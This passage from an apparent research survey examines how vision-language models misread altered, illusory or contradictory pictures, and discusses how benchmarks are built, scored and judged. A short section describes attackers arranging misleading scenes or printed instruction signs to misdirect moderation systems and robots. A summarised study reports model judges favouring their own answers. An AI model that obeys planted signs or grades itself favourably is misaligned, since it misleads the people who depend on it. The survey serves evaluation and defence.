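Every photograph in MSIBench shows a possible scene, so the results provide little evidence about how a model would plan around an impossible figure or a floating piano. Illusions may be more relevant to robots than impossible scenes are, because a camera pointed at real objects records only possible scenes. A robot could encounter an impossible scene only in a print, on a screen, or in a construction that looks impossible from one viewpoint.

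The other limit is the role of Google's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the descriptions and questions, which people then checked and revised. It also marked the open answers and the plans, and another Gemini model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came first in all three tasks. A judge might favour answers that resemble its own, but that can't explain the whole lead, because Gemini 3.5 Flash also beats Claude Opus 4.7 by 13 points on the true-or-false questions, which are marked by comparison with the answer key. Its lead on the open questions is 16 points. Bias from the drafting is harder to rule out. If the checkers missed a mistake in Gemini 3.1 Pro's reading of a photograph, a related model would be more likely to make the same mistake and be marked correct.

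### What someone could gain by arranging a scene

Someone who can put an object, a print or an image where a model will process it could cause a misreading in a system that other people rely on. A moderation service might approve a picture it should block, a shop's automatic checker might accept a false listing, or a robot might mishandle an object.

To make invisible noise that fools a model, an attacker usually needs access to the model's internals, repeated queries to it, or a similar model to practise on. A contradictory scene requires none of these, because it exploits expectations that many models share. Filters designed to remove noise won't help against such a scene, but a person who reviews the picture may notice the problem.

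Contradictory scenes also give an attacker less control than noise does. Noise can push a model towards a wrong answer the attacker chooses, while prior override produces the answer that common knowledge suggests. An attacker could use prior override to help something unusual pass as ordinary, but it is a poor way to make a model report something unexpected. Added text offers more control because it can state the desired wrong answer. However, *VisualMontage* (2026) reports that misleading arrangements of authentic images led models to accept false claims even without captions, and that adding text did not necessarily make the deception stronger.

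### What has happened with deployed systems

In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that commercial moderation services missed nearly all hateful messages hidden in illusion pictures. The same services also missed most of these messages when they were in plain view, so the illusions can't be the only cause of the low scores.

In a 2025 video, the YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot towards a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead, and the car went through it. According to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*, a prototype car with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, stopped in the same test. Futurism reported that Tesla fans disputed whether the test was fair. The test shows that a misleading scene can affect a production driver-assistance system, but it is weak evidence about multimodal language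 models because neither outlet establishes that Autopilot relies on one.

The evidence on robots that use multimodal models as planners comes from experiments. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026) reports that readable signs misdirected robots in a sorting task and that simple defences greatly reduced the risk. The signs contained instructions, so the robots went wrong by obeying text in their surroundings rather than by misreading a strange object.

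Many of the models that misread strange pictures and illusions in tests are commercial products, so these errors occur in real products. None of these studies documents a contradictory scene that caused a deployed robot, or any other system run by a multimodal model, to take a harmful action. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people have looked for such cases. In April 2026, Zhao, Hu and colleagues wrote in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* that researchers had not yet studied physical attacks on these models systematically.

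## How the tests are built and what their scores mean

*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on six tests with unusual or misleading pictures. The model scored 90.0% on one and 22.3% on another. Since the same model took both tests, the difference must come from the pictures, the questions and the marking.

### Building a test item

To test whether models count the sides of a stop sign or answer from memory, a researcher can show them a picture of a stop sign with seven sides instead of the eight used in most countries.

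A wrong count can be a prior override only if the model knows the usual number, such as the eight sides of a stop sign. Vo and colleagues checked for this knowledge in VLMBias by showing the models unmodified pictures. For the optical illusions, they asked for the illusion's name and its textbook answer.

The researcher can edit a photograph of a real sign, have an image generator draw a new scene, draw the sign with code, or look for an existing picture. Editing is meant to change only the number of sides and leave the road and trees behind the sign as they were. A newly generated scene may differ in other ways, and one of those differences might cause a wrong answer. Code guarantees exactly seven sides but produces an artificial-looking sign, and a picture from the web may already be in the models' training data.

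Image generators have learned priors too, so one asked for a seven-sided stop sign may well draw the usual octagon. Lan and colleagues list wrong counts, missing objects and unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture among the common faults. In their system, a reviewer draws a box around the fault, and the program sends only that patch and its surroundings to an image editor, then blends the repaired patch back into the original.

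A person also has to check the result. If nobody counts the sides, an octagon can enter the test labeled "seven". A model that answers "eight" is then right, but the test records an error that looks exactly like prior override. The checker should also reject a sign with a corner so blunt that people disagree about how many sides it has.

"How many sides does this sign have?" is a neutral question, but replacing "sign" with "octagon" would supply the wrong answer, and asking "Why does this sign have only seven sides?" would give away the right one. Vo and colleagues even called Nike's swooshes "stylized curves" to avoid naming the brand.

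The test must also include the unedited photograph, for which the right answer is "eight". Without it, a model that answers "seven" for every sign would get full marks.

Marking can also introduce errors. For counting questions, Lan and colleagues use a program that takes the first number in a response as the answer, so it would record "Eight is usual, but this one has seven" as eight. They reduce that risk by telling the models not to explain and by limiting most models' responses to between 8 and 16 tokens. Their scores therefore reflect short answers without written reasoning.

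### What the controls rule out

A good score on the original signs shows that a model can interpret the question and recall facts about the subject, but not that it can count sides. A plain seven-sided shape with no lettering would test counting better.

The originals are still useful for finding questions that are too hard even without the alteration. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 answered 93.2% of the counting questions correctly on the originals and 15.1% on the altered pictures, so the alteration clearly matters. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 47.6% on the original medical images and 41.5% on the altered ones. The study classes 56.8% of the model's answers to the altered images as following prior knowledge, but a model that fails on more than half the ordinary images may be unable to read them. On industrial pictures, GPT-5 did better with the altered versions (85.1%) than with the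 originals (72.6%).

A blind baseline tests the model without the picture. The model would presumably answer "eight" every time, which is right for the original signs but wrong for the altered ones. If it often got the altered signs right, the wording or the answer options would have to contain clues to the answer.

If the item offers the options 6, 7, 8 and "Not sure", shuffling them prevents a model from scoring well just because it tends to choose B. Rewording yes-or-no questions so that the correct answer flips prevents a model from scoring well just because it tends to say "yes". For the altered sign, the correct answer is no to "Does this sign have eight sides?" and yes to "Does it have some other number of sides?"

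Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary by chance. Hou and colleagues ran each model five times on VIA-Bench. On the 117 questions about the odd one out in a pattern, o3's scores ranged from 30.77% to 40.17% across the five runs. Averaging the runs reduces that variation, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 117 questions.

Human raters with no time limit can confirm that the label is right and the question makes sense. Adding a time limit tests whether people notice the oddity at a glance. Someone who sees the sign for a fifth of a second may well say "eight", and the VLMBias volunteers also gave the usual number more often when they had less time.

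Human scores also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Shahgir and colleagues report that each of the three raters for IllusionVQA scored above 85%, but the published 91.03% is for the raters' majority vote. The human score for CAIT, the test with reversed roles, is an average over five people. Hou and colleagues don't say how many people took VIA-Bench or how long they had.

### Answering without the picture

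VIA-Bench shows why a test needs a blind baseline, the score of a model that gets the questions without the images. The text-only GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.95% on apparent motion, because it can answer from the fact that a still image doesn't move. Hou and colleagues shuffled the options and reversed the polarity of some yes-or-no questions, but neither change prevents this, because the same fact answers either wording.

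Of the 23 models that received the pictures, 16 scored below the blind model on apparent motion, by the judge's marks. One version of InternVL3.5-38B scored 4.49%. These low-scoring models may have been describing the movement people seem to see in the pattern. If so, they failed because they took the question to be about appearance, and their low scores are weak evidence of how well they perceive the pattern.

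Without the pictures, GPT-4 Turbo also scored 61.11% on geometric and spatial illusions, roughly double the rate for random choice. One of those questions is "Can the figure shown in the image exist in the real three-dimensional world?" Few people would ask that about an ordinary box, so a model can guess from the wording that the answer is no. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 97.16% with the pictures, but only the 36 points above GPT-4 Turbo's score are good evidence that the pictures helped. The comparison is rough, because o4-mini without pictures might do better or worse than GPT-4 Turbo.

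### Scores far below chance

On VIA-Bench's questions about anomalies, such as six-fingered hands, the text-matching program scored GPT-5-chat at 0.25%. Each model answered the 239 questions five times, so that is 3 right answers out of 1,195. Random guessing would give about 340 right answers. The judge model marked 27 answers right, or 2.26%.

A model that assumes hands have five fingers could score this low. The models did about as badly on the altered animals in VLMBias, where they had to give a number and could not answer "Not sure".

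A cautious model would also score low on VIA-Bench, because "Not Sure" is never correct. GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.85% on the anomalies without seeing them, which it could have done by answering "five" or by declining to guess. Caution helps on one set of *SABRE* questions, such as one about the contents of a closed box, because "unknown" is always correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58% on that set and Gemini 3.5 Flash 11%.

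The marking may also have missed correct answers. The prompt asks for the format "Answer: []", and a model might put the number 6 in the brackets when the program needs a letter. The judge model can't correct this because Hou and colleagues show it only the response, without the question or the options, so it can't match the 6 to a letter. They also instruct it to convert "I'm not sure" and "Cannot determine" to option D, which is "Not Sure" in the published examples with four options.

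GPT-5-chat's other scores suggest that belief isn't the whole explanation. It scored about 8% on colour illusions, where random choice would score 28.36%, even though common knowledge doesn't favour any particular number in a colour-vision plate. It may have chosen "Not Sure" often, given numbers instead of the expected letters, or answered according to how the colours appeared. The model scored 85.54% on geometric illusions, so the program could evidently read many of its answers, but many of those questions need only a yes or no. Without a count of how often the model chose "five", chose "Not Sure" or gave an unreadable answer, its 0.25% score can't show how strongly the belief that hands have five fingers influences its answers.

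Marking errors can also raise a score. One of the program's rules accepts any letter from A to D that stands alone. If the program ignores capitalisation, as the lower-case "answer" in its other rules suggests, it could count the "a" in "a hand with six fingers" as a choice of option A. InternVL3.5-8B with reasoning scored 33.13% on colour illusions when marked by text matching but 20.70% when marked by the judge. Some of its responses ran out of space before reaching an answer, and stray letters in the unfinished reasoning may have earned it marks.

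Hou and colleagues also count empty responses as wrong. Some services return nothing when the output is too long, so models that write long chains of thought may lose marks for their length.

### Tests built from a model's failures

Shahgir and colleagues collected more than 3,500 pictures of illusions from the web for IllusionVQA and kept 374. They asked GPT-4V to describe each picture and dropped those that it described correctly. They wanted to exclude famous illusions that the model might have memorised, but the filter also removed illusions that it could work out without having memorised them.

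A made-up example shows how much this can lower a score. Suppose GPT-4V correctly describes 600 out of 1,000 illusions, so that 400 go into the test, and it then answers 59% of the questions about those. That is close to its real score of 58.85%. If it would also have answered correctly for the 600 it described, its score on the full 1,000 would be

$$\frac{600 + 0.59\times 400}{1000} = 83.6\%$$

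How often GPT-4V understands illusions in general is unknown, and 58.85% is not an estimate of it. Some of the wrong options also came from incorrect descriptions that models had produced, both with and without the picture, which probably made similar models more likely to choose them.

*SABRE* builds all its test items the same way. GPT-5.4 writes the specifications, other models draw or edit the pictures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash answers the questions. The system then discards every item that Gemini gets right and passes the rest to human reviewers.

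Their work matters more because of the filter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate stop signs are octagons mislabeled "seven", and Gemini answers 80% of the other 950 correctly. It fails on the remaining 190, and if it counts the octagons correctly, it is also marked wrong on all 50 mislabeled signs. The filter keeps these 240 items, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%.

The finished test has 400 cases in four sets. The table shows the percentage that each model got right.

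| Model | Unexpected object | Unusual material | Unusual number of parts | Unanswerable question | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 40 | 17 | 58 | 31.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7 | 52 | 17 | 17 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3 | 46 | 14 | 29 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 52 | 26 | 11 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 28 | 20 | 23 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 28 | 16 | 23 | 17.8 |

If nothing had changed after the filter, Gemini would have scored zero in every column. Its scores above zero probably come from reviewers' corrections to questions, answers and pictures, and from variation between runs. The filter did not use the other five models, but they still scored below 32%, so they evidently share many of Gemini's weaknesses. The test can't measure how often any of the six models fails on unusual pictures in general.

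The scoring is also strict. To pass a case with an unexpected object, such as a toaster in place of a laboratory microscope, a model must correctly answer all four yes-or-no questions about the pictures before and after the edit. Random guessing would pass one case in 16, or 6.25%, and four of the six models scored lower. A model that always reports the original object after it has been replaced would fail every case, even if it answered the other three questions correctly.

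### Famous pictures in the training data

The filter for IllusionVQA removed pictures that GPT-4V could describe in early 2024, but later models may have trained on the websites the pictures came from, or on the test itself. Vo and colleagues note that o4-mini scores 71.49% on IllusionVQA and suspect that models like it may have memorised common illusions. Altered illusions and ordinary look-alikes help show whether a model is recognising a familiar illusion or examining the picture carefully.

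New pictures avoid the problem for a while. *Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the published paper on CAIT, uses only computer-generated scenes, partly to make it less likely that models have already been trained on them. Once researchers publish the pictures, though, developers can train models on them, deliberately or not. Developers can also raise a model's score without using the test at all, by training it on similar pictures, as *Beyond Perception Errors* did with simple drawings of animals.

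### Model judges and small samples

Open questions usually need a model judge, and the choice of judge affects the score. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) used two judges to mark the same answers about scientific figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.2% with GPT-4o as judge and 90.7% with Mistral Large 3, while GPT-5.2 scored 84.9% and 88.4%. Gemini is ahead under either judge, but GPT-5.2 would appear ahead if its score came from a study that used Mistral and Gemini's came from one that used GPT-4o.

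A judge may also favour its own answers. *VIABLE* (2026) tested models as judges of assistance for visually impaired people. In its self-preference trials, GPT-5.4 apparently chose its own response in 94.2% of cases and the correct one in 1.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose its own in 73.3% and the much smaller Kimi-VL-A3B in 14.8%, so the problem isn't confined to weak judges.

Small samples make other comparisons unreliable. IllusionVQA has only seven upside-down pictures, so one answer changes the score by 14 points. To check whether artificial-looking pictures explain the low scores in *SABRE*, Lan and colleagues edited 20 real photographs to show unusual numbers of parts. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 6 of them (30%), compared with 26% for the generated pictures. Lan and colleagues conclude that the artificial look is not the main cause. But 6 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from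 about 12% to 54%, so the check could easily have missed a large difference.

There were also two trial tests of 20 items each, one on crowded scenes and one on spatial arrangements. No model got more than one answer right on either test. A model with a true success rate of 10% would still score zero on such a test about 12% of the time, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$.

### Where newer models stand

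Lan and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on five older tests in July 2026. Vo and colleagues had earlier listed the best published scores on the same tests, which allows a rough comparison.

| Test | Type of question | Earlier best score (%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias | Counting, and yes or no | 20.25 (o4-mini) | 60.3 |
| PhD-ccs | Yes or no | 81.2 (GPT-4o) | 82.3 |
| VLind-Bench | Yes or no | 89.4 (GPT-4o) | 90.0 |
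| ViLP | Naming what is shown | 70.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 70.3 |
| HallusionBench | Yes or no | 31.4 (GPT-4V) | 81.6 |

The VLMBias scores from 2025, including GPT-5's 30.72%, clearly no longer describe the best models. The jump on HallusionBench is harder to interpret, because the test groups its questions and the two scores may come from different scoring rules.

Scores on PhD-ccs, VLind-Bench and ViLP have hardly changed since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. One possible reason is that many of the questions that models still get wrong have incorrect or debatable answer keys, which would keep even a perfect model from scoring much higher. Another is that Gemini 3.5 Flash is one of Google's faster models, and a stronger one might do better. Either way, these tests seem to be of little use for measuring progress since 2024.

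ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, an undated product page, gives an even higher VLMBias score, 77.4%, for the company's Seed2.0 Pro. It lists Gemini 3 Pro at 50.6%, GPT-5.2 at 28% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.4%. All four models score between 81.6% and 87% on MMMU, a general test of questions with pictures, so general ability doesn't explain the 56-point range on VLMBias. Training on similar pictures might explain it, but the page doesn't describe how ByteDance trained the model, and the scores are the company's own. A fairer check would be to make new pictures of altered animals by the VLMBias method and test every model on them, without first removing the ones that some model gets right.

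Even 77.4% is well below the 93.75% that people scored on the VLMBias animals after a two-second look, though the comparison is loose because people were tested only on the animals. The gap is much smaller on CAIT, where Grok 4.3 chose the right caption for 89.3% of the scenes and people did so for 94.8%, a difference of about 22 scenes out of 400. Grok took less than a second on average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 80.5%.

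The best models score about as well as people on two parts of VIA-Bench. Gemini 3 Pro came within one point of the human score on apparent motion, and o4-mini came within two points on geometric illusions. These categories also have the highest blind baselines, meaning the scores models get without seeing the images, so matching the human score on them is weak evidence of human-like vision. On the anomalies, Gemini 3 Pro was more than 40 points behind people in late 2025.

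The *SABRE* comparison includes only models available by 20 July 2026. On related tests, newer models have improved by very different amounts. ByteDance's *Seed2.1*, also undated, lists GPT-5.5 at 55.9% on BabyVision, a test of perception, up from 37.4% for GPT-5.2 on the earlier page. It lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 22.2%, up from 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 passed the average score of young adults in July 2026. None of the 14 models tested a month earlier had. The models had to tell real portraits from generated ones after four labelled examples. A model can do that by finding traces of the image generator in a face with nothing impossible about it, so the result doesn't show that either model would count the sides of the stop sign correctly.

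## Whether longer reasoning, tools or training reduce the errors

A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs might do better if it reasoned for longer, received an enlarged crop of the legs, or had trained on similar pictures. Researchers have tried all three, and the results conflict most for longer reasoning.

### Four tests of longer reasoning

Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason made almost no difference to its score on VIA-Bench, the multiple-choice test of illusions and anomalies. Hou and colleagues ran the model five times with each of three prompts. It averaged 55.01% with the plain question, 54.86% with "Let's think step by step" added, and 54.32% with fuller guidance on how to reason. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model and probably reasoned under all three prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do without reasoning.

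Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which isn't a reasoning model, gained about one point from the step-by-step instruction (48.00% to 48.98%). All of the gain came from the apparent motion category, where its score rose from 78.97% to 93.72%. Hou and colleagues found that the model was using a shortcut there, relying on the fact that a still image can't move. Its average over the other five categories fell slightly, from 41.8% to 40.1%.

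The InternVL3.5 models allow a cleaner comparison, because Hou and colleagues ran them with reasoning on and off. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 52.73% without reasoning and 52.85% with it, but the effect varied by type of image. By the judge's marks, its score with reasoning rose by 10 points on apparent motion and fell by 17 on geometric illusions and 10 on anomalies. Reasoning raised the overall average to about 55% by text matching but lowered it to about 50% by the judge's marks, partly because some responses ran out of space.

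CAIT, the test with reversed roles, gives the most favourable results. Ling and colleagues first made each model reply with a single letter, then let it write a brief analysis before choosing. In a longer structured prompt, they told the model to describe the picture, work out what each caption meant, compare the captions with the picture and consider that the scene might be uncommon. The table shows the share of right answers for the eight instruction-tuned models, and how often the judges chose the right caption from the model's description of the picture alone.

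| Model | Judges with its description | One letter | Brief analysis | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.762 | 0.380 | 0.643 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.707 | 0.328 | 0.603 | 0.663 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.660 | 0.420 | 0.483 | 0.538 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.607 | 0.375 | 0.498 | 0.458 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.596 | 0.360 | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.584 | 0.373 | 0.485 | 0.413 |
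| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.548 | 0.475 | 0.458 | 0.490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.541 | 0.328 | 0.478 | 0.473 |

Seven of the eight models improved when they wrote an analysis, but only the two Qwen3-VL models did better than guessing. The other six scored between 0.45 and 0.55, the range that would contain about 95% of scores from random guessing. For these six, reasoning reduced the bias towards the ordinary caption but did not make them reliable at choosing the right one.

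Reasoning also takes time. Qwen3-VL-8B took 0.9 seconds per question when it answered with a single letter and 7.7 seconds when it gave an analysis. Alibaba's long-reasoning version of the model took 10.6 seconds and scored 0.640, no better than the ordinary version with a prompt. InternVL3.5-8B took 107 seconds and scored 0.545. A larger share of reasoning models' errors are also outright rejections of the scene as impossible.

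In VLMBias, Vo and colleagues compared answers by the number of tokens the model used for reasoning. For Grok-4, o3 and o4-mini, accuracy rose with length to a peak of about 40% and then fell, a decline the researchers call overthinking. However, the models determined how long they reasoned, and they may have reasoned for longer when a picture was hard to read. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the extra reasoning did harm. The rise is also weak evidence that longer reasoning helped, because a model may reason for longer when it has already detected something odd.

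MSIBench, the test built from misleading photographs, avoids this problem because Yang and colleagues set the amount of reasoning themselves. The table gives percentage scores, averaged over the versions with and without a misleading description for the two question formats. Each cell lists the scores in order from the least reasoning to the most.

| Model | True or false | Open question | Planning |
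|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (basic, medium, highest) | 51.33 / 58.02 / 56.36 | 50.50 / 59.62 / 55.81 | 43.93 / 49.53 / 57.01 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.70 / 79.70 | 85.46 / 84.63 | 63.55 / 57.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 64.38 / 62.45 | 52.10 / 56.53 | 20.56 / 22.43 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 46.63 / 52.66 | 42.04 / 47.24 | 25.23 / 33.64 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 47.51 / 54.70 | 38.99 / 44.31 | 24.30 / 32.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.92 / 59.07 | 52.99 / 50.72 | 36.45 / 29.91 |

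With more reasoning, GPT-5.5 did better at planning, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse on all three tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning can introduce unnecessary assumptions and distract a model from the scene. That may be true, but Gemini's planning score fell only from 68 correct plans to 62, out of 107. If the two runs were independent samples, that drop would be less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. GPT-5.5's gain of 14 correct plans is about two standard errors.

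The other two columns are more reliable because each is based on 1,808 questions. In both, GPT-5.5 did clearly better at medium effort than at its basic setting, but slightly worse at the highest effort than at medium. Similarly, GPT-5 scored higher on its low reasoning setting than on its high one when Khangaonkar and colleagues tested it on their pairs of inconsistent rooms.

### Whether reasoning entrenches a misreading

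These results might differ because the effect of reasoning depends on whether the model has read the picture correctly. If it has, but would answer hastily from its prior, reasoning gives it a chance to correct the answer, whereas if it has misread the picture, reasoning builds on the mistake. Hou and colleagues argue that reasoning can build on misreadings, because in the traces they examined the models wrote plausible justifications for what they had misperceived.

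Those traces can't explain a fall in accuracy on their own. Suppose a model misreads a six-fingered hand as having five fingers. It would probably answer "five" without any reasoning, so a page of reasoning in support of "five" leaves the score where it was. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = g - l$$

where $g$ is the share of questions that reasoning turns from wrong to right and $l$ the share it turns from right to wrong. Entrenched misreadings keep $g$ small, which would produce flat results like those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For accuracy to fall, reasoning has to spoil answers that would have been right.

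The best test would record how a model reads each picture before it reasons, then compare the effect of reasoning on pictures it read correctly and pictures it misread. CAIT allows a rougher test that compares models instead of pictures. Its judges' scores measure how much of each scene a model's descriptions convey. Across the eight models in the CAIT table, those scores have a correlation of about 0.88 with the models' own scores after a brief analysis. None of the eight models did better with either reasoning prompt than the judges did with its descriptions, as one would expect if reasoning can use what a model has read but can't supply what it missed. However, three of the six reasoning models slightly exceeded the judges' scores with the structured prompt, so those scores aren't a strict ceiling. The sample of eight models is also small, and a generally stronger model may be better at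 both describing and reasoning.

CAIT's results by subject fit the idea that reasoning corrects hasty answers. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to reply with a letter, it scored 0.297 on scenes with two people and 0.500 on scenes with two animals. The reasoning version scored 0.648 and 0.653. The gain was larger for people, where the prior had lowered accuracy more, and the gap between the two subjects nearly disappeared.

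There is much less support for entrenchment. In CAIT, reasoning moved even the models whose descriptions conveyed little up towards chance, whereas entrenchment should have kept them below chance. In VLMBias, longer reasoning was associated with a lower bias rate, even past the point where accuracy began to fall. Errors in the longest chains were therefore less often the expected answer, which suggests confusion more than a hardened prior. The best evidence for harm is that InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on anomalies fell with reasoning, from 26.36% to between 16% and 24% depending on the marking. Random choice would score 28.45% there, so some of the correct answers it lost may have been lucky guesses that reasoning replaced with "five".

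On ordinary pictures, reasoning helps with some tasks and hurts with others. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu et al., 2026) compared direct answers with written reasoning on 12 kinds of standard task. Reasoning raised average scores by 6.1 points in mathematics and 4.9 on questions about several images, but lowered them by 4.8 points in counting objects and 4.6 in locating them. Counting is the main task in VLMBias, so reasoning may make a model worse at counting the legs of a five-legged dog for reasons unrelated to the extra leg.

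*HalluWorld* (2026) tests whether models make false claims about a world whose facts are known. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions about what was directly observable, but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next. The paper suggests that a model can answer the first kind of question by rereading carefully, but has more room to invent plausible events when answering the second. This is only a parallel, since the test isn't about contradictory pictures.

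### Attention to the image as the text grows

Longer reasoning might stop helping because the image loses influence. When a language model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) points out that the image's share tends to shrink as the text grows. If the weights were all equal, the share would be

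$$\text{image share} = \frac{L_v}{n_t}$$

where $L_v$ is the number of visual tokens and $n_t$ the total number of tokens so far. A picture with 972 visual tokens and a question of 28 tokens would start with a share of 97%. After 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the share would be 972/4,000, or about 24%. Real models don't spread their attention evenly, and one that concentrated more and more on the image could avoid the decline.

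Measurements of attention suggest that longer reasoning doesn't prevent these errors. According to *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then falls steadily, while attention to the model's own text keeps rising. The pattern held on all four benchmarks and for every model tested.

The written reasoning changes in a similar way. Jin and colleagues divided chains of thought into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to mark two kinds of reflection: doubts about the picture ("Let me double-check the image") and doubts about the argument. Doubts about the picture became rarer throughout the chain, while doubts about the argument became more common until the middle and then rarer. When they hid essential details behind a mosaic, the chains contained more doubts of both kinds, but the models still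 seldom declined to answer.

A falling share of attention to the image doesn't prove that the image matters less, because the model may already have written down the relevant details. Once it has written "two legs in front, three behind", it can add up the legs without the picture. But if it wrongly wrote "two behind", nothing later in the chain is likely to correct it.

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* provides better evidence of cause and effect because it reports interventions as well as measurements. At regular intervals during the reasoning, the researchers either showed the model the image again or inserted a sentence such as "I have to look back". Both methods sharply increased attention to the image and improved the model's reasoning. The paper concludes that fading attention to the image is the fundamental reason that reasoning falls short of its full potential in multimodal tasks.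 The results suggest that it is one cause, but the inserted sentence may also help by prompting the model to check its work.

Fading attention can't be the main source of errors on contradictory pictures, because many of those errors occur before the model has written much text. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models in CAIT did worst when they answered with a single letter. In VLMBias, o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36.1% of the questions. Fading attention could still explain why reasoning fails to correct some of the errors, and why very long chains help little more.

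### Cropping, zooming and pointing

Cropping an image can give a model new visual evidence, which reasoning over the same visual tokens can't do. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for cropping, zooming and running code, but its accuracy on VLMBias rose only from 23.18% to 25.08%, partly because it used the tools on just 29.66% of the questions. If the tools changed nothing on the other questions, accuracy rose by about 1.90/0.2966 = 6.4 points where the model did use them, which is still far from enough to solve the problem.

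Accuracy also rose steadily with the time o4-mini spent using its tools and did not fall at the longest times. As with reasoning length, the model determined how long to continue, so this doesn't prove that making it use the tools longer would help. The result does suggest that part of the difficulty is deciding when to use a tool, since a model that predicts with high confidence that a dog has four legs has no apparent reason to zoom in on them.

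Jin and colleagues met a similar obstacle when they prompted GPT-4.1 to reason with tools. It tended to choose text-based tools, such as a calculator, over ones that would have helped it read the picture. In one of their examples, o3 used tools well. A mosaic covered the key information in an image, and o3 zoomed in on the covered area, found too little detail and declined to answer.

Training a model to mark what it counts may work better than giving it an optional tool. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, two open models trained to count, averaged 36.02% on VLMBias, about twice the average of the five main models, and their bias rates were less than half as high. A model that has to mark a location for each leg can't easily reach the total from memory alone.

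These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models that can crop pictures may do so more often. Cropping also suits some contradictions much better than others. It enlarges a fifth leg and can remove the background that encourages the usual answer, but a model would have to compare several crops to find the contradiction in a Penrose triangle.

### Prompts that direct the reasoning

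In CAIT, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.643 with a brief analysis and 0.750 with the structured prompt. Ling and colleagues report that nearly all the models benefited, except Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Their detailed results also show small declines for Gemma 3 4B and the 4-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. Longer instructions may do little for a model that can't describe the scene accurately.

Yang and colleagues designed a similar prompt for MSIBench. It instructs the model to inspect the visual evidence, then work out how the objects relate, and then reason about the true state of the scene. Each table cell gives the percentage score without the prompt, then with it.

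| Model | True or false | Open question | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.70 / 83.19 | 85.46 / 87.72 | 63.55 / 73.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.33 / 67.75 | 50.50 / 71.24 | 43.93 / 54.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.26 / 72.01 | 69.58 / 75.77 | 39.25 / 52.34 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.94 / 53.60 | 51.55 / 59.13 | 32.71 / 30.84 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 42.48 / 56.69 | 31.36 / 30.37 | 25.23 / 25.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.53 / 63.27 | 43.59 / 40.27 | 24.30 / 25.23 |

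The guided prompt helped GPT-5.5 much more than extra reasoning did on the two question formats. On open questions, the model scored 71.24% with the guided prompt, compared with 59.62% at medium effort and 55.81% at the highest effort. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced six fewer correct plans with more reasoning and 11 more with the guided prompt. How a model reasons therefore seems to matter more than how much it reasons, although GPT-5.5 did slightly better on planning at its highest effort than with the prompt.

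The three open models gained almost nothing on planning. InternVL3.5-2B gained 14 points on true-or-false questions, but it started at 42.48%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and its scores on the other tasks didn't improve. Similarly, reasoning raised the weaker models in CAIT only to chance.

Part of the benefit may come from alerting the model that something is odd, as CAIT's prompt does by mentioning uncommon scenes. The strange caption is always correct in CAIT, so anything that makes the model favour strange answers raises its score.

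### Fine-tuning on strange pictures

Ling and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 60% of the CAIT scenes and tested them on the rest. They left the vision encoder unchanged and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. On the task with one-letter answers, the 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 0.425 to 0.575, and the 3-billion-parameter version's rose from 0.400 to 0.581.

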